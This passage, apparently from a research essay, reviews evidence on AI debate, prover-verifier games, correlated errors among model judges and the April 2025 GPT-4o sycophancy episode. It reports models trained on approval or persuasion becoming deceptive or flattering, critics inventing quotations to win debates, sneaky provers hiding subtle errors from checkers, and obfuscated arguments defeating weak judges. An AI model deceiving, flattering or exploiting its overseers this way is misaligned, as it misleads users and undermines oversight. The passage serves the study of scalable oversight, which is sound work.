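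Only an auditor who can compare what the prosecutor says with the evidence can impose the penalty; a juror who saw only the speeches could not. The improvement is therefore encouraging for developers who have a reliable record to check against, but it doesn't show that novices' verdicts alone can train an honest advocate.

### How much carries over to ordinary training

Ordinary RLHF is gentler than training for persuasion in some respects. The model can usually choose its answer, unlike the political models and the prosecutors, and raters who can check the answer will reward the right one. The rewards also differ when a user has a firm opinion, because a model in a persuasion experiment gains nothing by agreeing with the listener, while an RLHF rater may like being told they were right.

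Results from training on an audience's choices are more relevant, because the audience is choosing what it likes. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models competed for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The shopping assistant is more relevant still, because its reward was customer satisfaction. When Liang and colleagues tested the trained models outside shopping, on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, the four kinds of misleading language increased by only 8 to 10 per cent. These results are a more cautious guide to ordinary advice than the shopping results.

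The effect of density probably carries over to RLHF as well. When the follow-up study restricted the models to short, slow replies, listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. People who rate answers for RLHF make similar judgements, so they would probably reward long answers with many factual claims, whether or not the additional claims were right. But the restriction changed both the length and the speed of the replies, so density may not account for the whole drop.

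The most direct evidence comes from the two versions of GPT-4o in the *Science* study. Hackenburg and colleagues consider them equal in scale and attribute their differences to OpenAI's post-training, which the researchers did not control and whose details are not public. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger gain than the researchers would predict from 100 times as much computing power. The share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. A developer's routine update can therefore have the same two effects as training for persuasion. But the researchers told both versions to persuade, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer one was less accurate when people simply asked it a question.

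## Models trained to win debates

The shopping assistant and the Old Bailey prosecutors had nobody arguing against them. Goldman's novice, by contrast, hears two experts who can each attack the other's case. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI models in a similar way. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, a judge who knows less than either picks a winner, and the training rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that defending a lie is harder than refuting one. If so, selecting models for persuasiveness could make judges more accurate.

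### Debaters with the story, judges without it

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on hard questions about stories from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues also used. Two copies of a model could read the whole story, and each argued for one of two answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story. A software tool checked every quotation against the text, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. They compared debate with consultancy, where a single consultant took questions and defended the wrong answer half the time. Transcripts in both formats had a 900-word limit.

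| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

With debate, judges who had seen only quotations from the story did almost as well as readers of the whole text. They also had a fair idea of when they were right. They were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and got 94 per cent of those right.

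Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive with best-of-N. A model wrote up to 32 drafts of an argument, and another model, which couldn't read the story either, picked the one most likely to convince a judge, regardless of which answer was correct. Consultants defending wrong answers gained more from this than those defending right ones, and judges became less accurate. The researchers suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong ones, much as in the worked example of cue collapse. In debate, however, the better a model was at winning, the larger its advantage when it had the right answer, and the more accurate the judge became.

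### Why winning can survive selection

Every answer can be polished or full of facts, so selection can spread those features to right and wrong answers alike. But only one side can win a debate. If the right side wins with probability *p*, the wrong side wins with probability 1 − *p*, and the likelihood ratio of winning is

*p* / (1 − *p*).

This ratio is about 7.3 for the people in Khan's experiment and about 3.2 for the language model. Both debaters can't win more often, so making both more persuasive changes the ratio only if skill helps one side more than the other.

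Khan and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings, the measure of skill used in chess, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. The odds that the right side wins are 10^(*d*/400), where *d* is the right side's rating minus the wrong side's. When a model debates a copy of itself, general skill cancels out and *d* is the advantage of having the right answer. An advantage of 200 points gives odds of about 3.2 to 1.

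Suppose one debater is 600 points stronger than the other, and the novice doesn't know which. The right side wins 99 per cent of the time when the stronger debater has the right answer, but only 9 per cent when the weaker one does. The average is 54 per cent, so the right side wins only about 1.2 times as often as the wrong side. Debate therefore needs opponents of roughly equal skill, which a developer can arrange by using two copies of one model. A novice listening to two human experts, or comparing chatbots from two companies, usually can't arrange this.

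### What the judges relied on

Khan and colleagues selected among arguments without changing the models. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small Llama model to debate copies of itself, rewarding it according to how confident the judge was in its side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the training, whereas training a consultant did not change it. The trained debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than they had before training. Their tactics also carried over well to a judge they had not trained against, but the consultants' tactics did not.

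The obvious explanation is Goldman's dialectical superiority, in which one expert answers objections and the other can't. Arnesen and colleagues examined this by changing how much the judge saw of each side:

- With one consultant, the judge was right 68 per cent of the time.
- With a consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged, accuracy was 72 per cent.
- When the judge read both consultants side by side, accuracy was 75 per cent, although neither consultant had seen the other's arguments.
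- With a real debate, accuracy was 77 per cent.

Replies to the opponent can therefore account for at most about 2 of the 9 points, and some of those 2 may come from differences in the debaters' training. One-round debates, which left no chance to reply, produced equally accurate verdicts. The judge seems to have compared the evidence on each side, with little regard for whose objections went unanswered. This suggests that novices can benefit from hearing both sides, but it does little to support Goldman's particular cue.

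The quotation checks mattered a great deal. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotation tool and left only arguments, a language-model judge became less accurate. They point out that without verified quotations, a debater could make up another version of the story in which its answer was correct. The judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, so free prose apparently helped the side that was wrong.

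### Debates without a hidden text

Experts usually have more than access to a story that the other person hasn't read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison between debate and consultancy to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate throughout, but this is a fairly weak test because half the consultants were defending wrong answers. Letting the judge answer alone is a harder baseline to beat. Debate beat it when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, except with the weakest judge. On the other tasks the gain was small or absent, and debate made the judge less accurate when it was the same model as the debaters.

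All the debaters in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* argued better for right answers than for wrong ones. Unlike in Khan's experiment, this advantage did not clearly grow as the debaters became more skilled. Debate looked better when one model could choose which answer to defend. Judges caught its wrong choices much more often when it faced an opponent than when it was a lone consultant, but they also accepted somewhat fewer of its right ones.

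*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people who were novices in the ordinary sense. The 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text to quote from. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50 per cent.

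This is encouraging, but the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, because many participants held a false belief about the topic. The likelihood ratio of winning was about 1.4, far below the 7.3 in Khan's experiment, though the two studies differ in much more than the quotations. A weighted combination of several people's votes did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among language-model judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

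### Training a solver against a critic

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives the best evidence on what debate does during training. When the model trained without an opponent, its accuracy had peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fallen. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read each solution and argued that it was wrong. The solver's reward was the share *r* of the judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was 1 − *r*.

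Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, which closed about 45 per cent of the gap to a model trained on the true answers. More usefully, accuracy then stayed near its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Developers who don't have the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that stays accurate even if they train for too long.

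In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured longer texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this problem but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training by debate will by default teach models to exploit the judge. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

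When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. The judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply did help in this case, restoring most of the lost accuracy, perhaps because there were so many false claims to rebut.

The researchers had instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned it no reward. In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. It learned this only slowly, although the same model could be trained to recognise correct solutions accurately. An expert can evidently know that an answer is wrong and still struggle to convince a weak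 judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain when a critic is useful. It reports tests of five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems, with no training and with a critic that was free to agree. In three pairs, the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly affected how often the judge rejected right answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Those critics were no better than the judges at recognising a correct answer, and the judges tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic would help when it recognises correct answers better than the judge does and the judge checks its opinion.

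In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N as a substitute for training because it takes less compute. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that a weak judge scored highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic counteracted this, but choosing the most damaging critiques had no clear further benefit. Allowing a rebuttal helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. These differences between tasks are tentative because the main experiments used only 28 questions.

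### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with primary-school mathematics problems.

The researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and made more mistakes. Rewarding correctness had left the cue unchanged in the worked example, but here it damaged readability. Nobody had selected against readability, but it declined because the reward did not depend on it.

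Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. They trained the verifier to distinguish right from wrong solutions, including solutions from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that did.

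Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people checked its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, the prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, but the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this gap a "legibility tax".

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, for example a single wrong step in turning a sentence into an equation. People caught fewer of them in later rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. The same model played both provers, so its instructions determined whether a clear, well-organised solution was a good sign or misleading. The helpful prover stayed honest because the researchers used an answer key to decide which solutions to reward. Developers don't have an answer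 key for the questions on which they most need help from a weaker checker. The method also worked poorly when the verifier was extremely small or as large as the prover.

### Is the truth easier to defend?

When models are trained to win debates, outperforming an opponent can remain a sign of credibility only if false positions are harder to defend against a competent opponent. The debaters' advantage when arguing for right answers supports this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also supports it, reporting that models argued most persuasively for positions they believed. But a model that sincerely believed a false position would presumably get the same benefit.

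Developers had already trained these models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters with the wrong answer would often concede. This reluctance to lie may also explain some of the truth's apparent advantage. If so, the advantage could shrink with models that lie willingly, and Khan and colleagues are unsure whether debate would work with deceptive models.

Even a willing and honest opponent may fail to expose a false argument. Arnesen and colleagues mention "obfuscated arguments", a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020. A debater can make a case so long and tangled that the opponent is sure it contains a mistake but can't show the judge where. Debaters have little room to do this when the subject is a short story with checkable quotations, but they may have much more when it is advanced science.

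Judges' own biases can also outweigh the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed debates in which people sided with the debater whose argument contained a cognitive bias in 121 of 196 cases. Those who based their verdict on inconsistencies sided with that debater in only 2 of 8 cases. The difference is suggestive, but eight cases are far too few to rely on. Carro and colleagues found that when similar judges discussed their verdicts in a group, those who were right but outnumbered gave way more often than those who were wrong but outnumbered. In more diverse groups, the pattern reversed.

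Most people who use a chatbot don't hear an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. They can ask a second model to attack the answer, but a model told to find fault may also find it in right answers, as Kenton's critic learned to do, so the user learns very little from the mere existence of an objection. An objection is useful if it points to something the user can check, such as a quotation that isn't in the source or a sum that doesn't add up.

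## Agreement between models, and between model and user

Someone who doubts a model's answer can ask a second model the same question and see whether the two agree. People do much the same when they get a second opinion from a doctor, and Goldman lists agreement from other experts among a novice's sources of evidence. How strongly agreement supports an answer depends on how the two came to agree.

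### When a second opinion adds evidence

Goldman argues against simply siding with the larger number of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who hears an opinion from the guru learns nothing more by hearing it from a thousand followers, even if the guru is very reliable and the followers are therefore just as reliable. The same is true of a rumour that everyone heard from one source.

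Goldman proves the point with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first expert endorses it, and Y the event that the second expert does. The evidence from both endorsements together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first fraction measures the evidence from the first expert's opinion alone, and the second measures what the second expert's agreement adds. If the second expert is equally likely to agree with the first whether the claim is true or false, the second fraction is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. A reflector need not agree every time, as long as the rate of agreement doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

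Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the first expert endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. That expert's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the chance that the claim is true to 80 per cent. The novice then hears that a second expert agrees.

| Second expert | Agrees with the first if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Ratio added | Chance that the claim is true |
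|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Non-discriminating reflector | 70% | 70% | 1 | 80% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Fully independent | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

Partial independence is therefore enough to make a second opinion useful. Goldman describes two ways the second expert can have it. She may reach her view by a separate route, as when two scientists run different experiments. Or she may start from the first expert's reasons, think of objections he missed, and find that they fail. In both cases she could have noticed a mistake that he didn't.

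The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume that experts were independent unless they had evidence against it, which would let them give weight to the number of experts who agree. Goldman replied that people who work in one field have very often learned from the same person or group, even if they never influence each other. His reply seems at least as strong for language models, which learn from much of the same text.

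### Coady's objection

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers (siding with the larger group of experts) is often a bad idea. But he thinks Goldman's case against it rests on a principle that isn't true in general, which he calls the non-independence principle. In his view, Goldman's formal argument for the principle needs an illegitimate assumption, and the examples that make it seem obvious are unconvincing. He does see some truth behind it, which he explains with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another, and each can see the earlier choices. After a few identical choices, it can be reasonable to copy them and ignore one's own evidence, so later choices reveal very little. Coady ends with a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

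A follower's agreement could be evidence if followers choose their gurus well. If reliable gurus attract more followers, then for a novice who doesn't know how reliable a guru is, a large following is evidence that the guru is reliable, even though each follower only repeats what the guru believes. Goldman's formula can allow for this, because followers would be more common where the guru is right and so would no longer be non-discriminating reflectors. The formula still holds, but it becomes harder to know which real groups' agreement it rules out as evidence.

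Language models don't choose whom to follow in this way. For these models, researchers can estimate the second fraction in the formula by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. One set, from the Helm leaderboard, has 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. One Google model and one from a company called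 Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

The same data allow a rough estimate of what a second model's agreement is worth. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer to 69 per cent of all questions, and to 24 per cent of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. Together with the 60 per cent figure, these rates imply that each model is right about 71 per cent of the time.

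| | If errors were independent and random | On Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one model's answer is right | 71% | 71% |
| The same, if a second model agrees | 95% | 86% |
| Ratio added by the agreement | 7.5 | 2.4 |

So agreement between these models was evidence that an answer was right, but far weaker evidence than a novice might suppose. Disagreement was more useful, because when the second model gave a different answer, the first was right only about 40 per cent of the time. These estimates combine averages over many pairs of models, most of which are now old. Errors in the answer key would also make the models look more alike than they are, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing a mistake.

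*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test, reports a similar result. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but no way of counting votes could pick it out. A novice who doesn't know in advance which model is best might still do better with the vote than with a model chosen at random.

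In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions about events whose outcomes are now known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share misconceptions, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

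Agreement between models is much better evidence when wrong answers tend to differ. If a problem has thousands of possible numerical answers, two models that err independently will seldom give the same wrong number. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that in such cases consensus between models can work better than a model trained to score each step of a solution. But it describes a "shared-error floor", the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer. No measure of agreement can detect those cases, because they look the same as unanimous correct answers.

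### AI judges that favour models like themselves

Developers increasingly use one model to judge another's answers, both in tests and in training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether judges are biased towards models that resemble them. Their measure of resemblance is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

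where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. The average Helm pair would score about 0.33, since the two models agree on 69 per cent of questions and independent ones would agree on 54 per cent. Goel and colleagues go further and use the probability that each model gives to every option, not only its top choice.

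In one study, nine language models marked the answers of 39 models to difficult questions without an answer key. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because models that resemble a good judge also tend to be more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges and remained statistically significant for all nine. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, though on the multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51.

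Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they graded models against another model's answers. The judge model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A novice who asks one model to choose between two others could therefore end up with the one that shares the judge's mistakes.

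Using a panel of judges helps less than the number of judges suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven families of models carried about as much information as two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges at about 3.5. The second estimate uses a standard formula for *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

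effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If ten judges count as only 3.5 independent ones, the correlation between them (ρ) must be about 0.2. At that correlation, no number of judges would count as more than about five. Choosing judges from different companies hardly reduced the correlation, but mixing leading commercial models with openly available ones helped.

Such a panel can look very trustworthy. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 pieces of maths tutoring dialogue. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78 but with the human consensus at only 0.52 to 0.60. Some of the human labels could be wrong, but someone who saw only the agreement between models would have had no reason to check. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes identifying cases where judges are likely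 to share a blind spot and checking those against outside sources instead of accepting the panel's verdict.

### Does the overlap come from training on approval?

Training on approval could make models agree on wrong answers, even if they never learned from each other, because each could learn the same misconception from raters. If two models, when wrong, are equally likely to give any of three wrong answers, they will match a third of the time when both are wrong. If raters find one of the three especially plausible, and training gives it ten times the weight of each of the other two, each model will give that answer in 83 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. When both are wrong, they will then match about 71 per cent of the time.

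This shows that the effect is possible, but not that it explains the figures above. The most relevant evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who made a preliminary comparison between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions tuned to follow instructions. The models were all similar in size, and one used Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design of most language models.

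| Pair of models | Similarity of base versions | Similarity of instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Something after the first stage of training evidently makes models more alike, but it may not be training on approval. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers tuned their models on similar sets of example instructions and answers. Tuned models have often also learned from human preferences, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Tuning may also make models more decisive, and the similarity measure rises when two models put more probability on the same option, even if their top choices haven't changed.

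There is better evidence for other causes. After adjusting for other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that two models on HuggingFace matched on their errors 7.6 percentage points more often if they had the same architecture, and 6.6 points more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different makers and designs. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than having the same maker. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They tested whether this was because stronger models fail mainly on harder questions, but similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest ones. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and good models may converge on those.

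Shared text probably explains some of the agreement between models too. Spiro grouped the forecasting questions by subject and found that human forecasters had erred in much the same pattern as the models before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87), so the models may have picked up the pattern from what people wrote. The result is weak, though, because it rests on only five subjects. Spiro lists training on human feedback as another possible cause and doesn't try to separate the two.

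None of these studies trained several companies' models on approval while keeping everything else the same, so the share of the overlap that comes from approval is unknown. This hardly matters to a novice with two matching answers, because a shared mistake weakens the agreement as evidence by the same amount whatever caused it. The cause does matter to developers, who could hire different raters much more easily than they could replace the internet text used to train their models.

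### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The link to approval is much clearer for agreement between a model and its user. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed it flattered them. OpenAI later said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

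OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from that week, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and to how recent the training data were, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

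The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and released the update. It has since called this the wrong decision.

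The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether users approved, and the new version had learned partly from users' approval. The warning came from people who had a different standard in mind, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy before release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This resembles the delayed feedback that helped with the shopping assistant, though a user flattered about a bad plan may stay satisfied for a long time. OpenAI's own accounts are the source for all of this. They contain no measurements, and the company described its diagnosis as an early assessment. The accounts are good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed model, but they don't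 show how much the ratings contributed in this case.

Newer models are still sometimes sycophantic. On his weblog, Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 about conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, where there is often no fact that the user or the model could check.

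### How a model can confirm a user's mistake

When a model agrees with a belief that a user mentions, the user seems to have gained a second opinion in its favour. In Goldman's terms, the user is the first expert and the model is the second. Suppose that 60 per cent of the beliefs a user mentions are true, and that a model endorses 95 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. A belief that the model endorses then has an 88 per cent chance of being true. If training on approval raises the endorsement rates to 99 and 80 per cent, that chance drops to 65 per cent, barely above the original 60. A user who hasn't noticed the change will still be 88 per cent confident.

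A model that agreed with everything would be a non-discriminating reflector of the user, who would be like a guru taking comfort from a follower's agreement. A follower usually just repeats the guru, whereas a model often supplies reasons the user hadn't thought of, and may even raise an objection and answer it. That looks like the second of Goldman's routes to independence, in which an expert tests someone's reasons before accepting them. But the user can't easily tell whether the model would have defended the opposite belief equally well.

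Asking several models doesn't help if the user tells each of them the same belief, since their answers may then match because they all reflect that belief. The user can at least partly avoid this by asking the question without giving an opinion, but the wording can still reveal one, as in a question that begins by asking why experts lie about something. If a model that nearly always agrees contradicts the user, the contradiction is worth taking seriously, because such a model seldom contradicts a true belief.

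### Why reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues' formula shows that training makes a feature more common when it goes with high rewards. They also measured how often this applies to sycophancy. They took factual questions with known answers and added a user's false belief. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In another, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

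On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the reward models gave a higher average score to answers that endorsed the user's mistake than to answers that corrected it. On the rest, they favoured the correction. The share was similar across reward models and sets of questions, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model. Training on these scores would push a model towards confirming the mistakes for which endorsement scored higher.

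To test whether these scores predicted the effect of optimisation, the researchers divided the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher, then applied best-of-N. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This is not very surprising, since best-of-N picks whatever the reward model scores highly. But the researchers had measured the scores on answers from a different model, so the direction of the bias seems to depend more on the prompt and the reward model than on the particular set of answers. The model was also more sycophantic across all the prompts after reinforcement learning than before it.

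Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who compare answers. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user can teach a reward model to favour agreement. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, their measure of bias is the average, over all such pairs, of

ln(P / (1 − P)).

A reward model that reproduces the raters' preferences exactly will score agreeing answers higher on average if and only if this measure is positive. If it reproduces them imperfectly, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

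The measure can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is blatant. They prefer agreement in 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the measure is slightly negative, at about −0.09, because their strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs their mild preference in the other nine. So raters who firmly reject the mistakes they notice can partly make up for being too lenient with the rest.

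Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with the user. The first is that a supportive answer can seem kinder, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people prefer answers that match the user's beliefs even after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities. The second is that the rater may share the user's false belief and think that the agreeing answer is correct. A better-informed rater would avoid the second problem but not necessarily the first. Neither bias favours one side of a debate, so a reward model could learn to favour answers that tell people on opposite sides that they are right.

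If shared mistakes matter a lot, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. The GPT-4o update fits the conjecture, because users who click thumbs up or thumbs down are rating replies to their own messages. But this is one case, and several other things changed at the same time.

### A penalty for agreeing

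The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract something from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief:

corrected reward = *r* − λ*A*.

Here *r* is the original reward, and *A* is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀),

where β is the strength of optimisation, *m*₁ is the average weight that training would give to agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the average weight for correcting ones. If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, the penalty is zero. If agreeing answers would get ten times the weight, the penalty cancels exactly that advantage, and the model endorses the mistake as often as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the result of ordinary training the least. It does not remove sycophancy that was there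 before.

They did not test the penalty in training. As they note, Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Nobody has yet shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the other benefits of training than a cruder one. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so in practice developers would use a single value of λ for all of them.

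Detecting agreement is the harder problem. A user may only hint at a belief, and an answer can endorse it through what it leaves out. Any detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against it can learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Training could then replace open flattery with flattery that users find harder to notice.

The penalty also applies only when the user's belief is false, so somebody has to know that it is. Developers can use questions with known answers and hope that what the model learns carries over to other questions. If they penalised all agreement instead, the model would contradict users whether they were right or wrong, and its agreement might be no more informative than before.

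Shapira and colleagues think their results support relying less on human ratings and more on explicit rules or supervision by other models. This would keep raters' wish to be kind from affecting the training, unless the supervising model had learned the same habit from people. Supervision by models would also bring back the problem Goel and colleagues found, that AI judges give better marks to models that share their mistakes. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, which suggests that a supervisor is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the model it supervises.

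## Stated confidence and visible reasoning

Someone who has only one model's answer can still ask how confident the model is, and can often read some of the reasoning it wrote before answering. Stated confidence and visible reasoning are useful in human experts partly because they expose the expert to risk. An expert who claims to be certain has more to lose if she is wrong, and one who shows her reasoning makes her mistakes easier to find. Stated confidence resembles the demeanour that Brewer and Goldman distrusted, but anyone can later check a stated probability against the outcome.

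### When stated confidence is informative

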